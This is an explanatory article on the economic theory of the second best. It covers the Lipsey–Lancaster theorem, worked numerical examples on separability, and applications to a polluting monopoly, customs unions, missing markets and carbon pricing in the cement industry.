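# The theory of the second best and the danger of partly approximating an ideal

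## What it means to come close to an ideal

The theory of the second best is a part of welfare economics, the study of how economic arrangements affect people's wellbeing. It deals with what to choose when the best arrangement is out of reach. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that the natural policy of staying as close as possible to the best arrangement can be wrong for an economy. If an ideal has ten conditions and one of them cannot hold, for example, it may be a mistake to keep the other nine. Political philosophers have since given similar warnings about ideals of justice, often citing the 1956 theorem and often meaning something less precise. A related worry arises about the long-term future, which some writers describe by rating a possible future as a fraction of the best one humanity could achieve.

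In each of these debates, people speak of coming "close" to an ideal, but the word has several meanings. A medical example is the easiest way to distinguish them.

### Two prescriptions

A doctor prescribes two pills. Pill A controls a critical heart condition, and pill B suppresses pill A's debilitating side effects. The patient ought to take both, but the pharmacy has run out of one. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, adapt this case from a 2019 book by the philosopher David Estlund. They point out that taking the remaining pill may be a bad idea, even though one pill is closer to the prescription than none. Pill B is useless without pill A, because there are no side effects to suppress. Pill A alone treats the heart but causes the side effects. The case leaves open how severe these are, but if they are severe enough, the patient is better off taking neither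 pill.

Suppose a doctor prescribes a rub for a patient's sprained ankle and drops for the patient's dry eyes. If the drops are out of stock, the patient should still use the rub, because it helps the ankle with or without the drops.

Suppose two patients are each prescribed two items but can get only one. Counted by items, they are equally close to the full prescription. But one patient was prescribed a rub and drops, which each help separately, while the other was prescribed two pills that work jointly. The number of items a patient gets doesn't show whether the items work separately or jointly.

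A value function assigns each option a number for how good it is. For the heart patient, suppose taking both pills is worth 10, taking neither is worth 0, taking B alone is worth −1 (a small downside with no benefit) and taking A alone is worth −4. A constraint is a fact that limits which options are available. The ideal, or first best, is the highest-value option that the basic constraints allow, which here is taking both pills. A condition is a feature or relation that holds at the ideal, such as "the patient takes pill A". The second best is the highest-value option left once a further constraint rules out one of the ideal's conditions.

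Suppose pill B is unavailable. The patient can take pill A alone, which has a value of −4, or take nothing, which has a value of 0. The second best is to take nothing, which meets neither of the ideal's conditions. Going from nothing to pill A alone is a reversal, a case in which meeting one more of the ideal's conditions lowers value. The patient with the ankle and eye problems faces no reversals. If the rub is worth 3 and the drops are worth 2, each adds that amount whether or not the patient uses the other.

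The theorist chooses which constraints count as "basic constraints". The doctor takes the existing drugs as given. Someone who imagined a heart drug without side effects would have a different ideal, with one pill in it. An ideal in this sense also need not be perfect. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) describes a model society that values freedom, equality and security but cannot have all three in full, because more of one means less of another. Its ideal has about two-thirds of full freedom and about three-quarters of full equality and full security, which is the best the society can do under the limits it starts with. Wiens notes that those limits can be as realistic or as fanciful as the theorist likes.

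The best-known decision of this kind in political philosophy is John Rawls's division of his subject into ideal and nonideal theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In ideal theory, Rawls looks for the principles of a perfectly just society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he assumes that people are generally willing to comply and that social conditions are reasonably favorable. Nonideal theory covers the problems that arise when people do not comply, including punishment. The reference entry *Ideal and nonideal theory* (2015) explains that Rawls worked on the ideal part first because he expected it to give a more systematic grasp of the nonideal problems.

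### Levels and ratios

The conditions so far either hold or do not, but many ideals involve amounts. A level condition fixes how much of one thing the ideal contains, while a ratio condition fixes the balance between two things. Wiens draws this distinction for moral principles and gives an example of each. The level example is the familiar demand that society satisfy every citizen's basic needs, and the ratio example is the demand that it meet those needs before equalizing political rights. The right balance need not be a fixed number. In Wiens's model, the best ratio of freedom to equality depends on how much equality and security the society has.

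A second medical case, which Wiens also takes from Estlund, shows why the distinction matters. A doctor prescribes one ounce a day of each of two liquid medicines that strengthen each other's effect, and explains that, up to one ounce, more of either is always better than less. The prescription sets two level conditions (one ounce of each medicine) and implies a ratio condition (equal amounts). Suppose the patient has only half an ounce of the first medicine left. The patient can meet the level condition for the second medicine by drinking a full ounce of it, or meet the ratio condition by drinking half an ounce. The full ounce is better by the doctor's rule, so the patient should meet the level condition rather than the ratio condition.

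The advice could easily go the other way for the heart drug (A) and its companion (B). If both are liquids and only half a dose of B is left, a full dose of A might cause more side effects than the remaining B can suppress. The patient may then do best on half a dose of each, which keeps the ideal ratio but leaves both doses below the ideal level.

Each of these patients stays close to the prescription in one respect and leaves it in another. The advice to get as close to the ideal as possible is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify what should be close to what. *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation*, a paper about ideals of good argument, also notes that approximating an ideal can be understood in more than one way, and that the second-best result concerns a specific one. The blog post *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* identifies it as the ratio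 sense.

### Three claims

Approximating an ideal here means choosing the available option whose features most resemble the ideal's. People who warn against it may mean that the best available option need not resemble the ideal, that meeting more of the ideal's conditions can lower value, or only that resemblance in features does not prove nearness in value. The heart patient's case illustrates all three claims, which may be part of why writers so often treat them as one. But they are separate, since the best available option can differ from the ideal even when meeting more of the ideal's conditions never lowers value.

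Suppose a village council planned to provide a doctor, a library and a swimming pool, but then its grant shrank. It can now afford either the doctor alone or both the library and the pool. Suppose also that the doctor is worth 10 to the village, the library 3 and the pool 2, and that each is worth the same whether or not the village has the others.

| Doctor | Library | Pool | Conditions met | Value | Affordable |
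|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | 15 | no |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | 13 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | 12 | no |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 10 | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | 5 | yes |
| no | yes | no | 1 | 3 | yes |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 2 | yes |
| no | no | no | 0 | 0 | yes |

Among the affordable options, the library and the pool together most resemble the ideal, since they meet two of its three conditions, but they are worth 5. The doctor alone meets one condition and is worth 10, so a council that chose by resemblance would choose wrongly. This happens because the budget forces the council to choose between one large good and two small ones. Meeting another condition always increases the value in this table, as any two rows that differ in a single column show.

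Making one improvement at a time can still go wrong even when there are no reversals. A council that starts from nothing gains 3 by building the library, then 2 more by building the pool. Both steps are improvements, but together they use up the money for the doctor.

Counting conditions may be too crude a measure of resemblance, since a doctor arguably brings the village closer to its ideal than a pool does. If the conditions are weighted 10, 3 and 2, the doctor alone is the closest affordable option. But those weights are the same as the values, so a council that already has them can rank its options without asking which looks most like the ideal.

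An option can resemble the ideal more closely than another and still be worse, even when there is only one quantity to choose. *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* gives an example in which the ideal level of some good is 7, only levels below 6 are achievable, and the best achievable level is 2. Similarly, if a river is seven spans wide and a town has material for only five, a two-span pier may be more useful than a five-span bridge that ends in midstream. Adding spans to the pier could therefore make it worse while bringing it closer to the ideal. This is not a reversal in the sense defined above, because the ideal's one condition, having seven spans, is never met, and meeting it would increase value.

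Reversals can also occur without affecting the best choice. Suppose the heart patient also has a sprained ankle, so that the full prescription is pill A, pill B and the rub, but the rub is out of stock. Taking both pills is the best available option and also the closest to the prescription, so approximation gives the right answer. Pill A alone is still worse than nothing, but the patient has no reason to consider taking it alone when both pills are available.

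A reversal does matter when the missing condition is the one that made the others worth having. Estlund's *Utopophobia* (2014) gives a social example. Institutions that let victims of injustice claim compensation may encourage people to think like victims and look after their own interests, so the best institutions for a society of highly impartial citizens might lack certain forms of compensation. That ideal includes both impartial citizens and the absence of these schemes. In a society whose citizens are far from impartial, abolishing the schemes would meet one more of the ideal's conditions, but Estlund thinks it might be a disaster. He offers no data for this conjecture, so it shows that such reversals are conceivable in politics, but not how common they are.

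The remaining claim is that a closer resemblance to the ideal does not prove that an option is better. This is the weakest of the three claims and the hardest to deny, because it takes only one case to establish it, either one where the best available option does not resemble the ideal or one where moving closer to the ideal makes things worse. Judging options by resemblance can make them seem better or worse than they are. Pill A alone matches half of the prescription but may leave the patient worse off than no treatment, while an operation that repaired the heart would match no part of the prescription and might be worth nearly as much as both pills.

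Hammerton and Patra hold that reasoning from resemblance is legitimate in many circumstances, because it can provide good evidence even when it isn't proof. They describe a patient whose doctor has diagnosed two minor, unrelated conditions and sent two bottles of pills, but who has lost the instructions for using them together. The patient reasons that unrelated conditions need separate treatments, that each medicine probably does some good by itself, and that taking both is therefore better than taking one, and taking one better than taking none. This is sensible, though it could be wrong, for instance if the medicines react badly with each other. The conclusion depends on the patient's belief that the two conditions are unrelated, which the heart patient, who also has two bottles, cannot assume.

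## The Lipsey–Lancaster theorem

The heart patient either takes a pill or doesn't, so it is easy to see how half a prescription could do harm. The danger is harder to spot in the cases Lipsey and Lancaster dealt with. In their model, every quantity can vary smoothly, and a small change in any of them changes total value only slightly. Wiens points out that people are tempted to approximate an unreachable ideal in just this kind of case.

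### How the paper came about

In the early 1950s, economists working on tariffs and on taxes kept reaching similar results without connecting them. Those who studied customs unions, in which countries drop tariffs on each other's goods but keep them on everyone else's, accepted that universal free trade was out of reach. Those who studied taxation accepted that governments could not rely on lump-sum taxes, fixed sums that people owe whatever they earn or buy. Both groups found that applying a rule from the ideal economy in one place, such as by abolishing a single tariff, did not reliably lead to the best available outcome.

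Gradoz (2025) compares three accounts of how a general theorem came out of this work in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*. In 1955, Lipsey and Lancaster were young economists at the London School of Economics, where Lipsey was writing a thesis on customs unions. Lipsey recalled that he was reading an article on tariffs by Andrew Ozga when he realized that several economists had each found a version of the same theorem. He told Lancaster, who replied that reading Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* had made him wonder why people insisted on meeting some of the conditions for an optimum when they could never meet them all.

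Lancaster remembered the idea striking both men during a conversation about customs unions and taxes on goods. He wrote a proof and sent it to the *Review of Economic Studies*, unaware that Lipsey was also planning a paper. Harry Johnson, an influential member of the journal's editorial board, got them to combine their work. In a 1972 letter, Johnson gave a less friendly account, writing that the idea was Lipsey's, and really Johnson's own, and that Lancaster had rushed a draft to the journal to secure the credit. Gradoz does not judge who was right.

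Lipsey and Lancaster's 1956 paper gave a general proof of the theorem, which they presented as a generalization of known results. It went into print with many typographical errors and mistakes in its proofs, and both men later used a corrected version from 1973 in their collected works. Lipsey and Lancaster (1973), in *The General Theory of Second Best*, describe earlier authors as rediscovering a single theorem in different guises. They credit the name to James Meade, whose *Trade and Welfare* (1955) had worked through several particular problems of this kind. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, acknowledges that Samuelson and, long before him, Vilfredo Pareto had already seen the main point, that if some of the conditions for an optimum fail, there is no presumption that meeting the others will help.

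### What an efficient economy requires

An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Many allocations are efficient, including some very unequal ones, so choosing the best of them requires a judgment about how to weigh one person's gains against another's. Lipsey and Lancaster represent that judgment with a value function, which economists call a social welfare function when it rates allocations for a whole society.

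Each condition in their theorem compares two rates of exchange. Suppose an economy produces bread, coffee and other goods, and society would be no better or worse off if it gave up two bags of coffee for one more loaf of bread. The marginal rate of substitution between bread and coffee is then 2. The marginal rate of transformation concerns production. If the resources that go into one more loaf could have produced one bag of coffee, this rate is 1.

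An economy with those two rates makes too little bread, because making an extra loaf means giving up one bag of coffee, and the loaf is worth two. As bread production expands, an extra loaf normally becomes worth less coffee, requires giving up more coffee, or both, so the gap between the rates narrows. Once the rates are equal, swapping coffee for bread brings no further gain. The best allocation therefore makes the two rates equal for every pair of goods, and Lipsey and Lancaster call these equalities the Paretian conditions.

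Competitive markets can make the two rates equal through prices. Shoppers adjust their purchases until the relative value they place on two goods matches the relative prices, while competing firms adjust production until each price equals marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Suppose a bakery has a monopoly and charges twice its marginal cost, while coffee sells at marginal cost. Shoppers buy less bread because of the high price, and the rate of substitution ends up at twice the rate of transformation.

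### The derivation

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the amounts of n goods. F(x₁, …, xₙ) is the value of having those amounts, and G(x₁, …, xₙ) is the amount of resources they require minus the amount available, so that G = 0 when the economy uses exactly what it has. The problem is to make F as large as possible while keeping G = 0. The standard way to solve it, the method of Lagrange multipliers, combines both functions in one expression:

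L = F − λG

The number λ acts as a price on resources. At the best allocation, a small change in the amount of any good leaves L unchanged, because otherwise some such change would be an improvement. Write Fᵢ for the value that a little more of good i would add, and Gᵢ for the resources that it would use up. Then, for every good,

Fᵢ − λGᵢ = 0

Each good is worth the resources that go into one more unit of it, valued at the price λ. To remove λ, divide the equation for good i by the equation for good n:

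Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

The left side is the marginal rate of substitution between goods i and n, and the right side is the marginal rate of transformation between them. Good n is the reference good, though any other good could be used. If all n − 1 equations hold, the two rates are also equal for every pair of goods that does not include good n.

Now suppose that one of the conditions cannot hold. Lipsey and Lancaster represent this with a further constraint on goods 1 and n:

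F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ, where k is not equal to 1

For the monopoly bakery, k is 2. A critic later objected that a real monopolist would not keep charging the same multiple of marginal cost when demand changed. Lipsey agreed, and replied that he and Lancaster had used a fixed k only as an illustration.

The second best is the allocation that maximizes F subject to both constraints, so the combined expression needs a second multiplier, μ, and the price on resources, now called β, may differ from before:

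L′ = F − βG − μ(F₁/Fₙ − k·G₁/Gₙ)

Write Hᵢ for the rate at which the expression in brackets changes as the amount of good i rises. At the second best, every good satisfies

Fᵢ − βGᵢ − μHᵢ = 0

Dividing by the equation for good n gives

Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ)/(βGₙ + μHₙ)

Without the two μ terms, β would cancel and the original condition would return. The new terms appear because an extra unit of a good uses up resources and may also make the further constraint harder or easier to satisfy. The product μHᵢ gives the value of this second effect, which can be positive or negative. The multiplier μ cannot be zero, because then all the original conditions would hold, including the one that the constraint rules out. The original condition for goods i and n therefore survives only if their effects on the constraint are proportional to the resources they use, that is, if Hᵢ/Gᵢ = Hₙ/Gₙ.

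Written out in full, the side effect of good i is

Hᵢ = (FₙF₁ᵢ − F₁Fₙᵢ)/Fₙ² − k(GₙG₁ᵢ − G₁Gₙᵢ)/Gₙ²

Here F₁ᵢ is the change in the value of an extra unit of good 1 when there is slightly more of good i. If good 1 is bread and good i is butter, F₁ᵢ is probably positive, because people with more butter have more use for another loaf. The other double subscripts work the same way. Finding the second best therefore requires facts about how goods interact, which the original conditions do not include. Lipsey writes that he and Lancaster thought second-best conditions were far too complex to be realistic guides to policy.

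### What the theorem proves

Lipsey and Lancaster wrote in 1956, in a passage quoted by Wiens, that once a constraint rules out a single Paretian condition, the rest, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable." "In general" has its mathematical sense here, meaning that a condition is not guaranteed to survive and will do so only for special forms of F and G. Lipsey and Lancaster proved only that the extra terms need not cancel, and sometimes they do. The theorem therefore does not show that a policymaker should abandon all the other conditions when one fails, though people often read it that way.

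The theorem also doesn't establish which way a policymaker should depart from a condition that has stopped being desirable. In the paper's tariff example, the best duty on one import can be higher or lower than a fixed duty on another, or even negative (a subsidy), depending on which goods people use together and which they use in place of each other. In 2017, Lipsey restated the result as saying that a policy's effect on welfare depends on its specific context.

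### A worked example

Suppose an economy makes three goods in amounts x, y and z, and the value of an allocation is the product xyz. Each unit of any good takes one unit of resources, so every marginal rate of transformation is 1. There is one unit of resources in total, so x + y + z = 1. An extra unit of x adds value at the rate yz, and an extra unit of z at the rate xy, so the marginal rate of substitution between x and z is yz/xy, or z/x. The Paretian condition for this pair is therefore x = z. Likewise, the condition for y and z is y = z. The ideal is one third of each good, with a value of 1/27, or about 0.0370.

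Now suppose a constraint forces z to be twice x. This means k = 2, as would happen if a monopolist sold x at twice its marginal cost while competitive firms sold z at marginal cost. A planner can still choose how much y to produce, so the condition y = z is attainable. The planner might think that, since one condition is already lost, it would be better to keep the other.

Keeping y = z when z = 2x gives x = 0.2, y = 0.4 and z = 0.4, with a value of 0.0320. Since x and z together use 3x of the resources, y is 1 − 3x and the value is 2x²(1 − 3x). The value peaks at x = 2/9, where its slope, 4x − 18x², is zero. The second best is therefore x = 2/9, y = 1/3 and z = 4/9, with a value of about 0.0329.

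| Allocation | x | y | z | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0370 |
| Second best when z = 2x | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.0329 |
| Keeping y = z | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.0320 |
| Keeping x = y | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.0313 |

The planner should therefore give up y = z even though it is attainable. Moving from the second best to the allocation with y = z is a reversal, because it meets one more of the ideal's ratio conditions but lowers value.

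In the allocation that keeps y = z, an extra unit of either y or z adds value at the rate 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the condition would be right if the planner could produce more z by itself. But every two units of z come with one unit of x, which is scarcer and adds value at the rate 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Averaged over the three units, resources spent on x and z together add value at a rate of about 0.107. The planner should therefore shift resources from y to x and z until a unit of resources is worth the same in either use, which happens when y has fallen to one third.

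Lancaster, quoted by Gradoz, gave an illustration with the same structure. It has a competitive industry, a monopoly that the government cannot change and a third industry whose price the government regulates. Lancaster concluded that the regulated price should generally be above marginal cost. In the numerical example, y is the regulated good, z sells at marginal cost and x sells at twice marginal cost. At the second best, z/y is 4/3, so the price of y should be a third above its marginal cost.

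Keeping y = z loses only about 3 percent of the value of the second best. The constraint itself causes a larger loss, making the second best worth 11 percent less than the ideal. The loss from keeping y = z depends on how badly the constraint distorts the economy. If z had to be only 1.1 times x, keeping y = z would lose less than 0.1 percent, whereas if z had to be ten times x, it would lose about 12 percent. The theorem's proof does not set a minimum size for the difference between the second best and the ideal, so it does not show that the two are always radically different, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. They can be, but in this example no good changes by more than a ninth of the total resources.

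The second best has the same amount of y as the ideal. If we describe the ideal by its levels (one third of each good), the second best meets one of the three conditions and the allocation with y = z meets none, so counting conditions favors the second best. The match in y depends on this value function and wouldn't occur with every other one. But Lipsey and Lancaster's proof uses ratio conditions, and counting those favors the allocation with y = z.

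The kind of constraint also matters, because some constraints put the ideal out of reach without giving the planner a reason to depart from y = z. Suppose that x is stuck at 0.2 but z can vary freely. The planner has 0.8 units of resources to divide between y and z, and the best division is 0.4 each. Keeping y = z was a mistake when z had to be twice x, but it is right here because making more z no longer brings more x. Or suppose that the only constraint is that the economy has 0.9 units of resources instead of 1. The best allocation is then 0.3 of each good, and every ratio condition holds. Wiens complains that political theorists often write as if any obstacle to an ideal were enough for the theorem's warning to apply.

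### Separability

A function is separable when the contribution of one variable does not depend on the values of the others. Separability can allow some of the ideal's conditions to hold in the second best, which is easier to see with a fourth good. Let the value be xyzw and the total resources still be 1. The ideal is now a quarter of each good, with a value of 1/256, or about 0.00391. If z must again be twice x, the second best is x = 1/6, y = 1/4, z = 1/3 and w = 1/4, with a value of 1/288, or about 0.00347.

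The condition y = w still holds, but y = z does not. A planner who kept both would produce 1/7 of x and 2/7 of each of the other goods, for a value of about 0.00333. The condition y = w still holds because, whatever amount of resources x and z use, the product yw is largest when y and w share the remainder equally, and dividing it equally doesn't affect whether z is twice x.

The constraint fixes the marginal rate of substitution between x and z, which is z/x. Neither y nor w appears in that ratio, so producing more of them does not make the constraint harder or easier to satisfy. Their side effects are both zero, and the original condition between them still holds. But z appears in the ratio and so has a side effect. Because y has none, the original condition between y and z fails.

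The condition between any two goods i and j still holds exactly when Hᵢ/Gᵢ = Hⱼ/Gⱼ. Call goods 1 and n the distorted pair. If the rates of substitution and transformation between them do not depend on the amounts of two other goods i and j, then Hᵢ and Hⱼ are both zero, and the condition between i and j still holds. This kind of separability does not generally preserve a condition between a good in the distorted pair and one outside it.

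The number of conditions that seem to fail can depend on which good is the reference. In the four-good example, if z is the reference good, the conditions for the ideal are x = z, y = z and w = z, and the second best breaks all three. If w is the reference good, the conditions are x = w, y = w and z = w, and the second best satisfies one of them. Both lists describe the same ideal, and the second-best allocation is the same either way. Lipsey and Lancaster's proof uses a reference good from the distorted pair, which may be one reason readers conclude that every condition must be abandoned.

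Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston examined these limits early on in *Welfare Economics and the Theory of Second Best* (1962), a discussion paper that appeared in a journal in 1965. Later studies include Jewitt's *Preference structure and piecemeal second best policy* (1981) and Blackorby, Davidson and Schworm's *The validity of piecemeal second-best policy* (1991). According to Wiens, this work shows that the conditions for the second best match those for the ideal if and only if F and G satisfy certain separability conditions.

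Additive separability, in which the value function is a sum of separate terms for each good, is not enough to escape the theorem, though Wiens treats it as enough. The three-good example is a counterexample. The function ln x + ln y + ln z is additively separable, and because it is the logarithm of xyz, it ranks every allocation as xyz does and gives the same marginal rates of substitution. The ideal, the constraint and the second best are therefore the same as before, and y = z still fails at the second best.

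All the conditions in Lipsey and Lancaster's list except the excluded one still hold only if the reference good has no side effect either. This can happen if each extra unit of that good is worth the same no matter how much of it there already is. Take the value function 2√x + 2√y + z, with three units of resources in total. The ideal is one unit of each good, with a value of 5. Now suppose a constraint keeps the marginal rate of substitution between x and z at 2 instead of 1. That rate is 1/√x, so the constraint fixes x at a quarter of a unit and doesn't affect the choice between y and z. The second best still has one unit of y, and the resources no longer used for x go into z. Its value is 4.75, and the condition between y and z still holds.

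Separability can also fail for goods outside the distorted pair. Suppose x is cars, w is gasoline, and cars are too expensive relative to z. An extra car is worth more to people who have plenty of gasoline, so the marginal rate of substitution between cars and z depends on w. If the economy produces more gasoline, people want more cars at the existing price, which partly corrects the shortage of cars. The second best is then likely to contain more gasoline, relative to y, than the ideal's condition for those two goods implies, even though neither is in the distorted pair.

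Economists disagree about how often separability holds in practice. Lipsey accepts that if two parts of an economy have no effect on each other, a fault in one gives no reason to change policy in the other. He says that he and Lancaster meant to exclude such cases when they wrote of a "general equilibrium", in which everything depends on everything else. McKee and West argued in 1981 that separability limits the theorem's scope enough to make second-best rules look manageable. Lipsey rejects this because he knows of few if any empirical demonstrations of separability. Wiens also regards it as a special case, and cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's remark that it would be surprising in an economy with thousands of products.

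Later research relies on a weaker assumption. A group of goods is weakly separable if the way people rank combinations of those goods does not depend on what else they have. Tea and coffee might form such a group if a person's preferences between them stay the same however many hours the person works. Gauthier and Laroque (2009) give a general argument, based on separability and the available information, for why the best policy in a second-best setting sometimes follows first-best rules. *Incentive separability* (2023) describes their contribution as showing that first-best reasoning can apply to the weakly separable goods alone, whatever distortions affect other decisions in the economy.

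The obstacle in this research is usually an incentive constraint rather than a fixed gap between two marginal rates. The constraint limits a government to policies that people will go along with given what they privately know. Still, as in the four-good example, first-best rules can determine how to divide resources among the goods in the group, as y = w does, but not how much the group as a whole should receive.

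## When correcting one economic fault at a time helps or harms

Most governments make policy piecemeal, correcting one fault while others remain. A competition authority breaks up monopolies and an environment ministry taxes pollution, often with little regard for each other's work. Unless the activities they regulate are separable, either correction can raise or lower welfare, depending on how the faults interact.

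### A polluting monopoly

A monopolist usually produces too little, because it can charge more by selling less. A firm that pollutes without paying for the harm usually produces too much. The economist James Buchanan pointed out in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) that when a single firm does both, making it pay for its pollution can reduce welfare.

Suppose buyers will take Q units of a good when the price is 10 − Q. Each unit costs the producer 2 and does 3 worth of harm to the neighbors. Welfare is what the good is worth to buyers, minus the cost of making it, minus the harm. The first unit is worth almost 10 to buyers and each later one is worth a little less, so Q units are worth 10Q − Q²/2. Subtracting 5 per unit for cost and harm gives

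W = 5Q − Q²/2

Taxes do not appear in W because one person's payment is another's revenue. Welfare peaks at an output of 5, where the price equals the full cost of a unit, including the harm.

Competing firms expand until the price equals their own cost plus any tax. A monopolist stops sooner, because selling one more unit means cutting the price of all the others. Its revenue is Q(10 − Q), so an extra unit brings in only 10 − 2Q. It expands until this extra revenue equals cost plus tax. The lecture slides *Non competitive output markets* derive this rule for any demand curve. With no tax, 10 − 2Q = 2, so output is 4.

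| Competition | Pollution tax of 3 | Output | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| no | yes | 2.5 | 7.5 | 9.375 |
| yes | no | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| yes | yes | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |

The ideal has two conditions: firms compete, and polluters pay for the harm they do. Meeting both raises welfare from 12 to 12.5, but meeting only one lowers it. The monopolist already restricts output, which offsets the overproduction that unpriced pollution would cause and leaves output only one unit below the best level of 5. A tax alone pushes output further below that level, and competition alone pushes it far above.

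Now suppose the monopoly cannot be removed. With a tax of t per unit, the monopolist produces (8 − t)/2, which equals the ideal output of 5 when t is −2. The best policy is therefore to pay the polluter a subsidy of 2 per unit, whereas the usual remedy for pollution is a tax. Welfare is then 12.5, as in the ideal, even though neither of the ideal's conditions is met.

The subsidy is less attractive when we look at who gains. The firm's profit rises from 16 to 25 and buyers gain 4.5, but harm to the neighbors rises by 3 and taxpayers pay 10. The total rises by 0.5 only because the value function weights every dollar equally, whoever receives it. If the regulator could cap the price at 5, the monopolist would also produce 5 units, at no cost to taxpayers. The subsidy is the best policy only if the regulator can do nothing except tax or subsidize output.

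The result also depends on how much harm each unit does. If the harm were less than 2, competition alone would raise welfare. If it were more than about 5.3, the full tax alone would raise welfare, because even a monopolist would then be producing far too much. Both corrections would lower welfare on their own only if the harm were between those two figures, so a regulator has to know roughly how harmful the pollution is to use Buchanan's warning.

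### Customs unions and missing markets

The two faults of the polluting monopoly affect the output of one good. Faults can also interact across borders, as Jacob Viner showed in *The Customs Union Issue* (1950), one of the studies behind Lipsey's early work on tariffs. Viner argued that whether a customs union is an improvement depends on whose goods the partner's goods replace. Many economists had assumed that any customs union was an improvement because it was a step toward free trade.

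Suppose a country can make a shirt for 20, buy one from a neighbor for 16, or buy one from a more distant country for 12. It charges a tariff of 5 on each imported shirt. Shoppers buy the distant country's shirt for 17, because a domestic shirt costs 20 and the neighbor's costs 21. If the country forms a customs union with the neighbor, the neighbor's shirt falls to 16 and shoppers switch to it. They save 1 per shirt, but the government loses 5 in tariff revenue. The country as a whole now pays foreigners 16 for a shirt it used to get for 12. Viner called this trade diversion. Shoppers will also buy a few more shirts at the lower price, which makes up for part of the loss.

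With a tariff of 10, the same union helps. Shoppers first buy domestic shirts at 20, since the distant country's cost 22 after the tariff and the neighbor's cost 26. When the union lowers the neighbor's price to 16, the country stops spending 20 to make a shirt it can buy for 16. Viner called this trade creation. In both cases the union meets one more condition of free trade, but free trade with everyone would be better, at 12 per shirt.

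A missing market can also be a fault. In the ideal economy, people can insure against every risk, but in real economies many kinds of insurance do not exist. Oliver Hart's *On the Optimality of Equilibrium when the Market Structure Is Incomplete* (1975) gives an example in which opening one of several missing financial markets makes everyone worse off. This can happen even though nobody has to use the new market, because when many people trade in it, they change the prices of ordinary goods, and the old prices may have been protecting people from risks they could not otherwise insure against.

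David Newbery and Joseph Stiglitz described a case of this kind in *Pareto Inferior Trade* (1984), although the new market in their case is for goods. Suppose the people of a region spend $100 on grain every year, whatever the price. Farmers harvest 100 tons in a good year and sell them at $1 a ton, and 50 tons in a bad year at $2 a ton, so they earn $100 either way. Then a road opens to a similar region that has its good harvests in this region's bad years. The two regions together always have 150 tons of grain and $200 to spend on it, so the price settles at about $1.33 a ton. Farmers now earn $133 in a good year and $67 in a bad one. If they cannot insure against this new risk and it worries them enough, they will plant less grain. The average price then rises, and buyers can end up worse off too.

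Hart showed only that such losses are possible. In 1995 Ronel Elul showed that, when enough risks are uninsurable, in almost every economy of this type there is some new asset that would harm everyone and a different one that would benefit everyone. A government that knows only that a market is missing therefore has very little basis for deciding whether to open it.

### Carbon pricing in the cement industry

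Buchanan thought that a tax covering the full harm of pollution was suitable only in "situations of competition". Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann answered in 1984 that the gains from such a tax would probably far exceed any losses from monopoly. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, estimated these gains and losses for the US Portland cement industry.

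Cement plants emit a great deal of carbon dioxide and sell mainly within their own regions, where they often have only a few competitors. Some regions import much of their cement, so a domestic carbon tax can shift production to foreign plants that pollute just as much, an effect economists call leakage. According to an earlier version of the study, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), imports supplied 65 percent of the Seattle market in 2006 and none of the Dallas or Denver markets.

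In the 2013 version, Fowlie and her coauthors used data from 1980 to 2006 to estimate how buyers respond to prices and what it costs firms to produce and invest. They then simulated the industry over 30 years. In each simulated year, firms decide whether to enter or leave a regional market and whether to add or close capacity, and then choose how much to produce. The researchers compared welfare under several carbon policies with welfare under no policy.

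Under the simplest policy, firms buy a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, which in this model works like a carbon tax. Under grandfathering, firms receive free permits based on past production. A government can also hand out permits in proportion to current production, so that making more cement earns a firm more permits. Or it can charge firms the full carbon price and put a matching charge on imports.

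Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, a summary of the published study, reports that all four policies reduce welfare if the carbon price equals the harm and the harm is below $40 a ton. At $30 a ton, making firms buy all their permits reduces welfare by $18 billion. If the harm is $45 a ton, the best carbon tax is only $5 in coastal markets, which face foreign competition, and $15 in inland markets. A matching charge on imports deals with the leakage and raises the best coastal price to $25. This exceeds the inland price because coastal markets tend to be more competitive, so there is less monopoly power for the carbon price to worsen.

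Giving firms permits linked to their current production does better than making them buy permits, because it rewards them for producing more. It works much like the subsidy to the polluting monopolist, except that the firm still pays something for its emissions. Once the harm exceeds $40 a ton, both these permits and the import charge raise welfare.

Most of the damage comes from firms closing capacity. With carbon priced at $21 a ton, Fowlie and colleagues found a negligible loss when they held each market's plants fixed. The loss exceeded $1 billion when they let firms close capacity or leave, because the remaining firms faced less competition.

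These are simulations of a policy that the United States had not adopted. The 2013 version excludes four markets with more than five firms, among them Los Angeles and Atlanta, where monopoly power was presumably weaker. It also leaves out soot, sulfur dioxide and other local pollutants that cement plants emit along with carbon dioxide. Both omissions probably make carbon pricing look worse than it is.

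The value placed on the harm matters even more. The 2013 version covered values up to about $65 a ton, but in 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the harm at roughly $190. The case for Buchanan's worry is much weaker at that value, just as the full tax in the invented example becomes worthwhile when each unit does enough harm. The study is good evidence that a carbon price equal to the harm can be too high in a concentrated industry, but its estimates of welfare losses apply only if the harm is fairly small.

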